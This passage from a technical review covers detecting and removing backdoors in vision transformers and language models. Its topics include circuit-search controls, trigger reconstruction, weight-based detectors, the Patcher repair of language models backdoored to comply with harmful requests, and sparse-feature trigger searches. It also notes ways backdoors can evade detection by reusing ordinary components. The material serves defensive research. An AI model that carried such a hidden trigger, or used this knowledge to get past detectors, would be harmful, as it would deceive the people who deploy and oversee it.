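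The two models should start from the same pretrained weights and receive the same fine-tuning, apart from the poisoned examples. If they were trained from scratch with different random seeds, head 3 in layer 8 of one model would have no particular relation to head 3 in layer 8 of the other. Since the unpoisoned model has no backdoor to search for, the experimenter can take the edges of the poisoned model's circuit, patch the same edges in the unpoisoned model, and check whether the trigger changes their contribution to the target class.

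Comparing the circuit with the unpoisoned model is especially important when the attacker has changed only the final classification layer, as Subramanya, Saha and colleagues did in their 2022 experiments. A search would still return a circuit, but its edges would carry the same signal in the unpoisoned model.

### Random circuits and unseen images

Cutting any 204 edges may weaken a backdoor just by disturbing the model. The comparison should therefore include random circuits with the same number of edges of each type, in similar layers. Otherwise, many of the random edges might have no route to the output, which would make the real circuit look better than it is.

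Comparing against one random circuit isn't enough, because that circuit might perform much better than average by luck. In Żukowska and colleagues' test with weapon captions, the error rate after steering random edges had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points over three seeds, compared with 0.2 points for the rifle circuit. A backdoor circuit would have about a 1% chance of outperforming all of 100 matched random circuits by luck.

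The final tests should use images not used in the search, including some from true classes that were absent from it, because the circuit may contain edges that help only with those 128 photographs. For instance, if most of them showed animals, the search might keep edges that suppress animal classes and miss those needed to override the score for "bus".

### Overlap with the target class

A backdoor could produce the label "goldfish" by activating the components that recognise real goldfish, or it could use other components. To find out which, the experimenter also searches for the circuit that recognises real goldfish, then measures its overlap with the backdoor circuit using the Jaccard index.

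The index means little without a baseline. Suppose each circuit has 204 of the 2,041 edges, roughly the size of Vi-CD's circuits for ordinary classes in ViT-B. For two random circuits,

expected shared edges = 204 × 204 / 2,041 ≈ 20.4

expected Jaccard index ≈ 20.4 / (204 + 204 − 20.4) ≈ 0.05

Random pairs would rarely overlap by more than 0.08, but that threshold is too easy to beat because almost any circuit in the model may need certain edges, such as those from the token vectors into the first MLP layer. A fairer baseline is the overlap between the backdoor circuit and the circuits for classes unrelated to the target. If the target class's circuit overlaps with the backdoor circuit more than those of 19 unrelated classes do, it ranks first out of 20, which would happen by chance 5% of the time.

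Repeated searches provide a ceiling. Vi-CD's circuits for the same class had an index of 0.6 to 0.8 when the photographs changed, so even a backdoor that used the target class's circuit completely wouldn't reach 1. The result can be placed between the two limits:

relative overlap = (J − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor is 0.25 and the ceiling is 0.70, a J of 0.30 gives a relative overlap of 0.11, and a J of 0.60 gives 0.78. This works only if the circuits are similar in size, because a circuit of 102 edges that lies entirely inside one of 204 has a J of only 0.5.

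Finding the class circuits requires inpainted contrast images, because an ordinary photograph has no trigger to remove. This difference in method could lower their overlap with the backdoor circuit, but it affects the target class and the unrelated classes equally, which is another reason to use the unrelated classes as the baseline. Tiny-ImageNet takes its classes from ImageNet, so downscaled versions of ForAug's inpainted photographs may be good enough.

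A high relative overlap would suggest that the trigger makes the model behave as if the target object were present. Cutting the whole backdoor circuit would then probably damage recognition of the real object, so it would be better to intervene on the edges that carry the trigger's signal into the shared part. A low overlap would suggest a separate route that a defender could remove more safely, but it could also arise because two heads are redundant and each search kept a different one.

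The test suggested for Gaperon's French backdoor would help to distinguish these explanations. One would remove the shared and unshared edges separately, each time measuring the ASR and how often the model recognizes genuine target-class images.

A single overlap index could also hide differences between layers. A vision backdoor built like Gaperon's French backdoor would overlap little with the target class's circuit in early layers and more in later ones. Only 474 of the 2,041 edges end in the first six layers, so one has to calculate the floor and ceiling separately for each half of the layers.

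### Removing the circuit

The untriggered twin is useful for finding the circuit but misleading for testing whether removing it works. Replacing every edge's value with the twin's would reduce the ASR to zero and return every image to its true class, so larger cuts would tend to look better. The test also can't show how a cut affects ordinary images, because an untriggered image is its own twin and replacing its edge values changes nothing.

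The removal test should instead replace the circuit's edges with their average values over many untriggered images, calculated separately for each token. The same replacement applies to triggered and ordinary images, so any damage will show. The circuit passes if the test meets four conditions:

- The ASR falls to about the rate at which an unpoisoned model assigns these images to the target class.
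- Recovered accuracy rises towards an unpoisoned model's accuracy on the same triggered images. This is a fairer goal than accuracy on ordinary images, because the trigger distorts the picture.
- Accuracy on ordinary images holds, and so does the share of genuine target-class images that the model recognises (recall).
- No backup path takes over.

Karayalçin and colleagues' weight edit, which removes a single backdoor direction from the whole model, sets a standard for the first three. These are its results for the three suggested models, in per cent. The paper doesn't define one column, which is again most likely recall.

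| Trigger | ASR | Recovered accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Target-class recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanNN | 99.8 → 0.8 | 0.1 → 43.7 | 75.2 → 74.9 | 92 → 88 |
| SSBA | 99.3 → 0.1 | 0.6 → 58.5 | 76.2 → 76.0 | 94 → 90 |
| WaNet | 99.5 → 0.7 | 0.4 → 60.4 | 62.7 → 61.6 | 94 → 70 |

There is almost no room to improve on the attack success rate. A circuit could still improve the results by restoring more TrojanNN images to their true class, or by removing WaNet's backdoor without misclassifying a quarter of the genuine target-class images.

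To check for a backup path, the experimenter needs to measure m as well as the ASR. Suppose that after the cut, m is −1 on triggered images and −5 on untriggered ones. The ASR may be zero, since the true class outscores the target class. But the trigger still raises m by 4, compared with 14 before the cut, so 29% of its effect remains. Repeating the search on the damaged model would show which edges carry the remaining effect. Any edge that has an effect only after the cut is probably part of a backup path.

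### Predictions for static and distributed triggers

Existing measurements suggest that the two kinds of trigger will have different circuits. The first two rows of this table extend findings from backdoored models to the proposed search, and the last two are inferences from how the triggers and the model work.

| | Static trigger | Distributed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Components with the largest effects | attention heads, mainly in the last layers | MLP layers, spread over the later part of the model |
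| Signal reaches [CLS] | in the last few layers | from about the middle |
| Patching only a few early patch tokens | stops the backdoor if they contain the trigger | has little effect |
| Main difficulty for the search | several heads may do the same job | many edges may have effects close to the threshold |

The first row comes from He and colleagues, who studied CLIP, so it may not apply to a model trained only to classify images. The second comes from steering experiments by Karayalçin and colleagues. Hufe and colleagues also found that visible text, which resembles a static trigger, enters CLIP's [CLS] token through heads in the second half of the model.

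Even a distributed trigger's circuit must contain attention heads, because only they can carry the signal into [CLS]. MLP edges should still have the larger effects. This prediction would be wrong if the SSBA and WaNet circuits consisted mostly of edges between heads.

The trigger in Blended is a fixed pattern that covers the whole image, so its circuit could show which of these two properties matters. If the circuit relies mainly on MLP layers, the trigger's spread over the image probably matters more, whereas if it relies on late heads, the fixed pattern probably does.

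### Where the design could fail

Using logits avoids saturation in the final probabilities, but attention weights can saturate too, especially with the conspicuous patches that Huang and colleagues studied. If a head gives a token a share w of its attention, the gradient of w with respect to that token's attention score is w(1 − w), which is 0.25 when w is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when w is 0.98. The gradient ranking will therefore underrate the edges that direct a head's attention to the trigger.

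Exact patching doesn't rely on gradients, but it may also miss such edges. If several earlier components all push a head's attention towards the trigger, removing one may barely change the attention. One remedy is to make the trigger fainter until it works on about half of the images, then repeat the search. Near that point, small changes in the signal should have visible effects. The circuit for a faint trigger could differ from the one for the full trigger, so the edges from the first search need testing at full strength.

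Redundancy also makes the results harder to interpret, because neither search alone gives a complete diagram of the backdoor. In Żukowska and colleagues' repeated searches, the least stable edges were those leaving attention heads, which are also the most likely to matter for a static trigger. A claim about a particular head should therefore state how many of the 20 searches found its edges.

Vi-CD's graph doesn't show which head reads the trigger, because the heads in a layer share one attention input. To find the head, only the edges already in the circuit need to be split. Each edge into attention becomes 36 edges, one for each query, key and value input of the 12 heads. If the circuit has ten edges into layer 8's attention, splitting them requires 360 tests, or about 46,000 forward passes with 128 images. Comparing the results for queries and keys with those for values would also show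 whether the signal changes where a head attends or what it copies.

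## What can a defender do without knowing the trigger?

Every search described so far compares a triggered input with a matched one that lacks the trigger. A defender who has downloaded a model and a few hundred ordinary images has only inputs without the trigger. The backdoor does nothing on those images, so patching between them can't show which components carry it. The defender can try to reconstruct the trigger, look for traces of the backdoor in the weights, or wait until someone captures a triggered input.

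The US intelligence research agency IARPA funded a large programme on this problem, TrojAI, which began in 2020. According to IARPA, research teams built detectors and competed in rounds, with results posted on a public leaderboard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes reconstructing the trigger as arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Examining the weights was much faster but worked best on small models, and only when similar models were available for comparison. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. According to the report, removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem.

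### Reconstructing the trigger

The classic method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It assumes that a backdoor makes one class unusually easy to reach. For each class t, it looks for a single small change that sends every available image to t. The change consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 set how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

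x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Gradient descent adjusts m and Δ to minimise

loss( f(x′), t ) + λ · (sum of the mask values)

The loss is low when the model f assigns the changed images to t, and the other term penalises large masks. An ordinary class usually needs a large mask, because the pattern has to outweigh the picture's content. The target class of a BadNets backdoor needs only a small square. Neural Cleanse therefore flags any class with an abnormally small mask. Suppose the median mask size is 100, the median distance from it is 10, and one class needs only 20. The anomaly index is (100 − 20) / (1.4826 × 10) ≈ 5.4, above the usual cut-off of 2. The constant 1.4826 makes the median distance comparable to a standard deviation.

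This works for small patches but not for a trigger like WaNet's, which warps each image differently and so can't be written as one mask and one pattern. Later methods, such as UNICORN (2023), also search for changes in the network's internal features. Karayalçin and colleagues see two problems with using feature-space methods on vision transformers. These methods generally look for a set of backdoor neurons, but a feature in the residual stream need not line up with individual neurons. They also examine only the features extracted at the end of the network.

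BackdoorBench tests defences on ViT-B/16 and three convolutional networks. Citing its 2025 edition and online leaderboard, Karayalçin and colleagues report that defences which work well on convolutional networks do significantly worse on vision transformers. Three pruning defences (ANP, EP and BNP) do worse because they rely, as Wu and colleagues point out, on batch normalisation layers, which a standard vision transformer lacks. Even on a convolutional network, Wu and colleagues found that most of the defences they tested handled the BadNets attack well but struggled with Blended. The defences also did worse on Tiny-ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes.

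A defender often can't tell by looking whether a reconstructed trigger is the real one. One TrojAI team tried to make reconstructions more recognisable with FEUD, a method in which one model describes the reconstructed pattern in words and another redraws it as a more natural picture. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. For FEUD's reconstructions of four patch triggers, between 17% and 92% chose correctly. For four triggers that restyled the whole image, the average was 12.5%, the same as guessing.

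Text, unlike images, has a natural list of candidate triggers, so a defender can try a large number of words. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes two detectors that do this. One looks for words that draw attention away from the rest of the sentence, and the other for unusually low scores for the correct label. Both target text classifiers such as BERT. For today's large language models, Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection infeasible because there are too many possible inputs, and a trigger may be an abstract concept rather than a word.

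### Tracing a circuit with an approximate trigger

A defender can paste a reconstructed trigger onto ordinary images to create behaviour inputs and use the unaltered images as contrast inputs. The circuit search then runs as it would with the real trigger. However, the optimisation that reconstructs the trigger only requires the pattern to produce the target class, and the pattern may do so through a different circuit from the one the real trigger activates.

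For example, let m be the target class's score minus the true class's score, and suppose m is −6 on an ordinary image. The real trigger activates two heads, A and B, each of which adds 8 to m. The reconstructed trigger activates only A.

| | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | −6 + 8 = 2, target class | −6 + 16 = 10, target class |
| After cutting A | −6, true class | −6 + 8 = 2, target class |

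A search with the reconstructed trigger finds A. Cutting A reduces that trigger's attack success rate to zero, but the real backdoor still works.

Wu and colleagues trained convolutional networks with a BadNets trigger in one position and tested it in others. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with the trigger in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right corner, but not in either bottom corner. This result did not hold on CIFAR-100. The further the trigger moved from its original position, the fewer neurons it activated. With Blended, stronger trigger patterns were more likely to activate the backdoor than weaker ones. A defender who reconstructs a trigger at the wrong strength or position may therefore trace only part of the mechanism.

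The reconstruction may also have nothing to do with an attack. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop "natural trojans", weaknesses that come from misleading patterns in ordinary training data, such as cows always appearing on grass. If a method reconstructs one of these instead of the planted trigger, the resulting circuit would describe a real flaw, but fixing it would leave the attacker's backdoor in place.

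The defender can reduce these risks by repeating the reconstruction from different random starting points. If several patterns lead to the same target class through mostly the same edges, those edges are better candidates for the backdoor than edges found with only one pattern. To disable the backdoor, the defender should still test the edges from all the circuits, since each pattern may have activated a different part of the backdoor.

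### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

Karayalçin and colleagues propose a detector that requires no images and takes about a minute per model. In the final classification layer, each class i has a readout vector cᵢ, and the class's score rises when the [CLS] state points along cᵢ. The researchers suspected that a backdoor creates a shortcut by which early layers already write in the target class's direction. They therefore multiply cᵢ by the matrices W through which the first few blocks write to the residual stream, and compute

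sᵢ = number of entries of | cᵢᵀ W | greater than a threshold t

The paper's formula counts the large entries in this way, though its text describes adding up their values. The class with the highest score is suspicious if it stands far above the rest:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max( standard deviation of the other scores, t )

The detector flags the model if Z exceeds 3. For example, suppose five classes score 14, 4, 3, 3 and 2, and t is below 0.7. The standard deviation of the lowest four scores is about 0.71, so Z is 10 / 0.71 ≈ 14. If the top class scored 5 instead, Z would be 1.4 and the model would pass.

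The detector easily identified the correct target class for WaNet and BPP. SSBA was often borderline, and TrojanNN left no clear sign. This fits the steering results, in which distributed triggers reached [CLS] earlier than static ones. The detector therefore complements attention-based defences for vision transformers, which work best on patches. But its output depends on the threshold and the number of layers, and the main text gives no false alarm rate for unpoisoned models. A defender who tries dozens of settings might find one with Z above 3 in a model with no backdoor. An attacker who controls training can also try to defeat any detector whose workings they know.

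A correct detection would make a circuit search easier in two ways, although nobody seems to have tried this. It identifies the target class, so a method like Neural Cleanse would have to reconstruct a trigger for only one of Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes. Each large entry of cᵢᵀW also belongs to a particular MLP neuron or attention-head channel, which suggests where to look first. But a detector that uses only the weights can't supply a triggered image.

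### Starting from one captured input

A single triggered input may be enough to recover the trigger. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) repairs a language model after a user reports one prompt that led to an unsafe response. The defender has the model's weights and 300 clean prompts, half harmful and half harmless, but doesn't know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

Patcher looks for the words in the prompt that most affect the response. If r is the reported response and eᵢ is the vector of the i-th token in the prompt x, the token's score is

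Sᵢ = ‖ ∂( −log p(r | x) ) / ∂eᵢ ‖

A high score means that a small change to this token would greatly change the probability of the response. A clustering algorithm divides the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and Patcher treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. It then inserts these tokens into the harmful prompts and fine-tunes the model to refuse the prompts both with and without the trigger. Two further loss terms penalise changes in the model's behaviour on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts without the trigger.

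Gao and colleagues tested five ways of planting a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASR) for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they had also fine-tuned to classify film reviews.

| Repair | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 95–99% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92–97% |
| Pruning followed by fine-tuning | 94–99% |
| Patcher without triggered prompts | 88–96% |
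| Mudjacking, an earlier repair method, given the exact trigger | 10–32% |
| Patcher | 0–1% |

Patcher's advantage depends largely on finding the trigger, since without triggered prompts it did little better than ordinary fine-tuning. But finding the trigger isn't enough, as Mudjacking's results show. Without its penalties on other changes, Patcher still removed the backdoor, but the model's accuracy on film reviews fell to 49%, no better than guessing. Across the Llama tests, the full method lowered accuracy by one to five percentage points on the task the model had been fine-tuned for.

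A defender doesn't have to identify the trigger exactly. Patcher found 90 to 98% of the trigger tokens, and 9 to 19% of the tokens it selected were ordinary words. A few extra words do little harm, but missing part of the trigger could leave the backdoor working. The same is probably true of a circuit search, where extra words add edges that a later test can discard.

The method may work somewhat less well than these results suggest. Four of the five attacks used the same trigger phrase, "Current year: 2026", and by default half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, though Gao and colleagues also report near-zero attack success rates at other levels from 5% to 60%. The clustering step always produces a high-scoring group, even when the reported failure has nothing to do with a backdoor. A defender could help rule out such a false alarm by inserting the suspected trigger into other harmful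 prompts and checking whether the model complies.

Patcher produces the same prompts with and without the trigger, which a circuit search requires, although Gao and colleagues did not run one. For an image classifier, a defender could similarly locate a suspicious patch in a captured image and paste it onto other images. If the classifier then assigns those images to the target class, they can serve as behaviour inputs. This would not work for WaNet or SSBA, whose triggers differ from image to image. A captured WaNet image shows the result of the warp but not the original picture, so the defender has no matched contrast input.

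Knowing the trigger also makes its signal inside the model much easier to recognise. Reese and colleagues trained probes on 40 language models by subtracting the average residual stream when a backdoor was inactive from the average when it was active. They recorded each backdoor's best AUC across all layers, and the median was 0.993. In most cases performance levelled off after the fourth of the 32 layers, which suggests that these models, like Gaperon, detect the trigger early. The average AUC was 0.998 when the training data placed the attacker's response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text.

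### Searching through sparse features

A defender may know what a backdoor does without knowing what triggers it. In the 2025 research post *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the response to the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a topic, rather than arbitrary strings.

Their simplest method uses a sparse autoencoder, which provides a dictionary of recognisable features. They computed the gradient of the loss for the known response on ordinary prompts, then compared it with each feature's direction to estimate which features, if present, would make the response more likely. They also used a more elaborate method, in which they trained a combination of a few features to produce the response on ordinary prompts.

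Both methods worked on three simple backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer any question about fruit, and the two highest-scoring features concerned fruit and harvests. Another responded only when a prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The simpler method first found features for snow and then, when the prompts mentioned snow, the features for fruit. In the third case, Hua planted a backdoor and told Qin only the response, a sentence about pseudoscience. Qin used the suggested features to write test prompts and correctly identified the trigger as astrology combined with prophetic-sounding language.

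The methods failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on false reports that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then searched for the reason it warned people about bananas. The results included features for food safety, gluten and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts. They also asked an unmodified Llama model to name two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for a feature related to Mars. The simpler method placed such a feature in the top ten for only one of the three layers tested. The more elaborate method found combinations that produced the desired answers but had no recognisable connection to the trigger.

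Qin and colleagues call their successes weak evidence, because the backdoors always gave the same response, which was related to the trigger. They suggest that realistic mechanisms may be harder to reverse, or that the supplied response differed too much from what the model would have generated. They have stopped working on this approach.

Sparse features can be hard to interpret even when the trigger is known. Reese and colleagues trained autoencoders on a question-answering model poisoned to respond to the word "playfully" and on an unpoisoned model. The active features changed in the poisoned model, but similar changes appeared when they compared inputs with no real trigger, so they couldn't conclude that the autoencoders had learned a feature for the backdoor.

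Image classifiers are easier to defend in one way, because their outputs are a fixed list of classes and a defender can test each one. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs may have no feature for triggers such as a white square or a slight warp. Neither of these studies tested images.

### What would a circuit add to cheaper repairs?

Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest repair, and its success depends on how the backdoor was planted. On a convolutional network, Wu and colleagues found that the attack success rate after fine-tuning first rose with the share of poisoned training data and then fell sharply. In one case, the model trained with 5% poisoned data already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, compared with 92% for the model trained with 10%. Fine-tuning had little to correct at the lower rate, so it hardly changed the model and the backdoor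 remained. Pruning suspicious neurons can work well, but the results depended strongly on how many neurons each method removed.

Patcher shows that a defender who knows the trigger can remove a backdoor without knowing which components carry it. Projecting the backdoor direction out of the weights also requires knowing the trigger but not the circuit. Since a defender can repair the model without finding the circuit, finding it is worth the effort only if it has some other use.

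Circuit discovery might be most useful for checking whether a repair has worked. Karayalçin and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found adversarial perturbations could reactivate backdoors in models that had supposedly been cleaned. Reese and colleagues warn that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. If a circuit search had identified the edges that carried the trigger's signal, the defender could patch the same edges after the repair. If the signal still travelled most of the way, that would suggest the repair had blocked only the last step. Circuit discovery might also help the defender cut the backdoor more selectively, so that the model can still recognise the target class.

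There seems to be no direct comparison between cutting a backdoor circuit and these cheaper repairs in a vision transformer. BackdoorBench provides suitable models and a score for such a test, the defence effectiveness rate:

DER = ( max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in ordinary accuracy) + 1 ) / 2

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. The weight edit by Karayalçin and colleagues already averages about 0.95, so the comparison should focus on recovered accuracy and target-class recall, which the score does not include.

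### When a backdoor looks normal

Most detectors look for something unusual, such as a small mask, a class with large weights in early layers or a head whose attention is abnormally concentrated. A backdoor that reuses ordinary components may produce none of these signs. Suppose a trigger added to a picture of a bus activates the heads that normally recognise goldfish, each to about the level that a real goldfish would produce. A detector that compares each head with its usual range would find nothing wrong, because only the combination of active goldfish heads and a picture of a bus is unusual.

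Gaperon's French trigger uses some of the model's ordinary language heads. A detector can't treat activity in those heads as suspicious, because they are also active whenever the model reads or writes ordinary French. To find the backdoor, it would have to flag cases where the heads are active but nothing in the prompt calls for French.

A detector that looks for unusual combinations of components needs more ordinary data to learn what is normal, because there are far more combinations than individual components. Unpoisoned models also respond to misleading cues. For example, a picture of a grassy field might activate some of the components for cows. An alarm would show that the model's answer doesn't match the rest of the picture, but not whether someone planted the cause.
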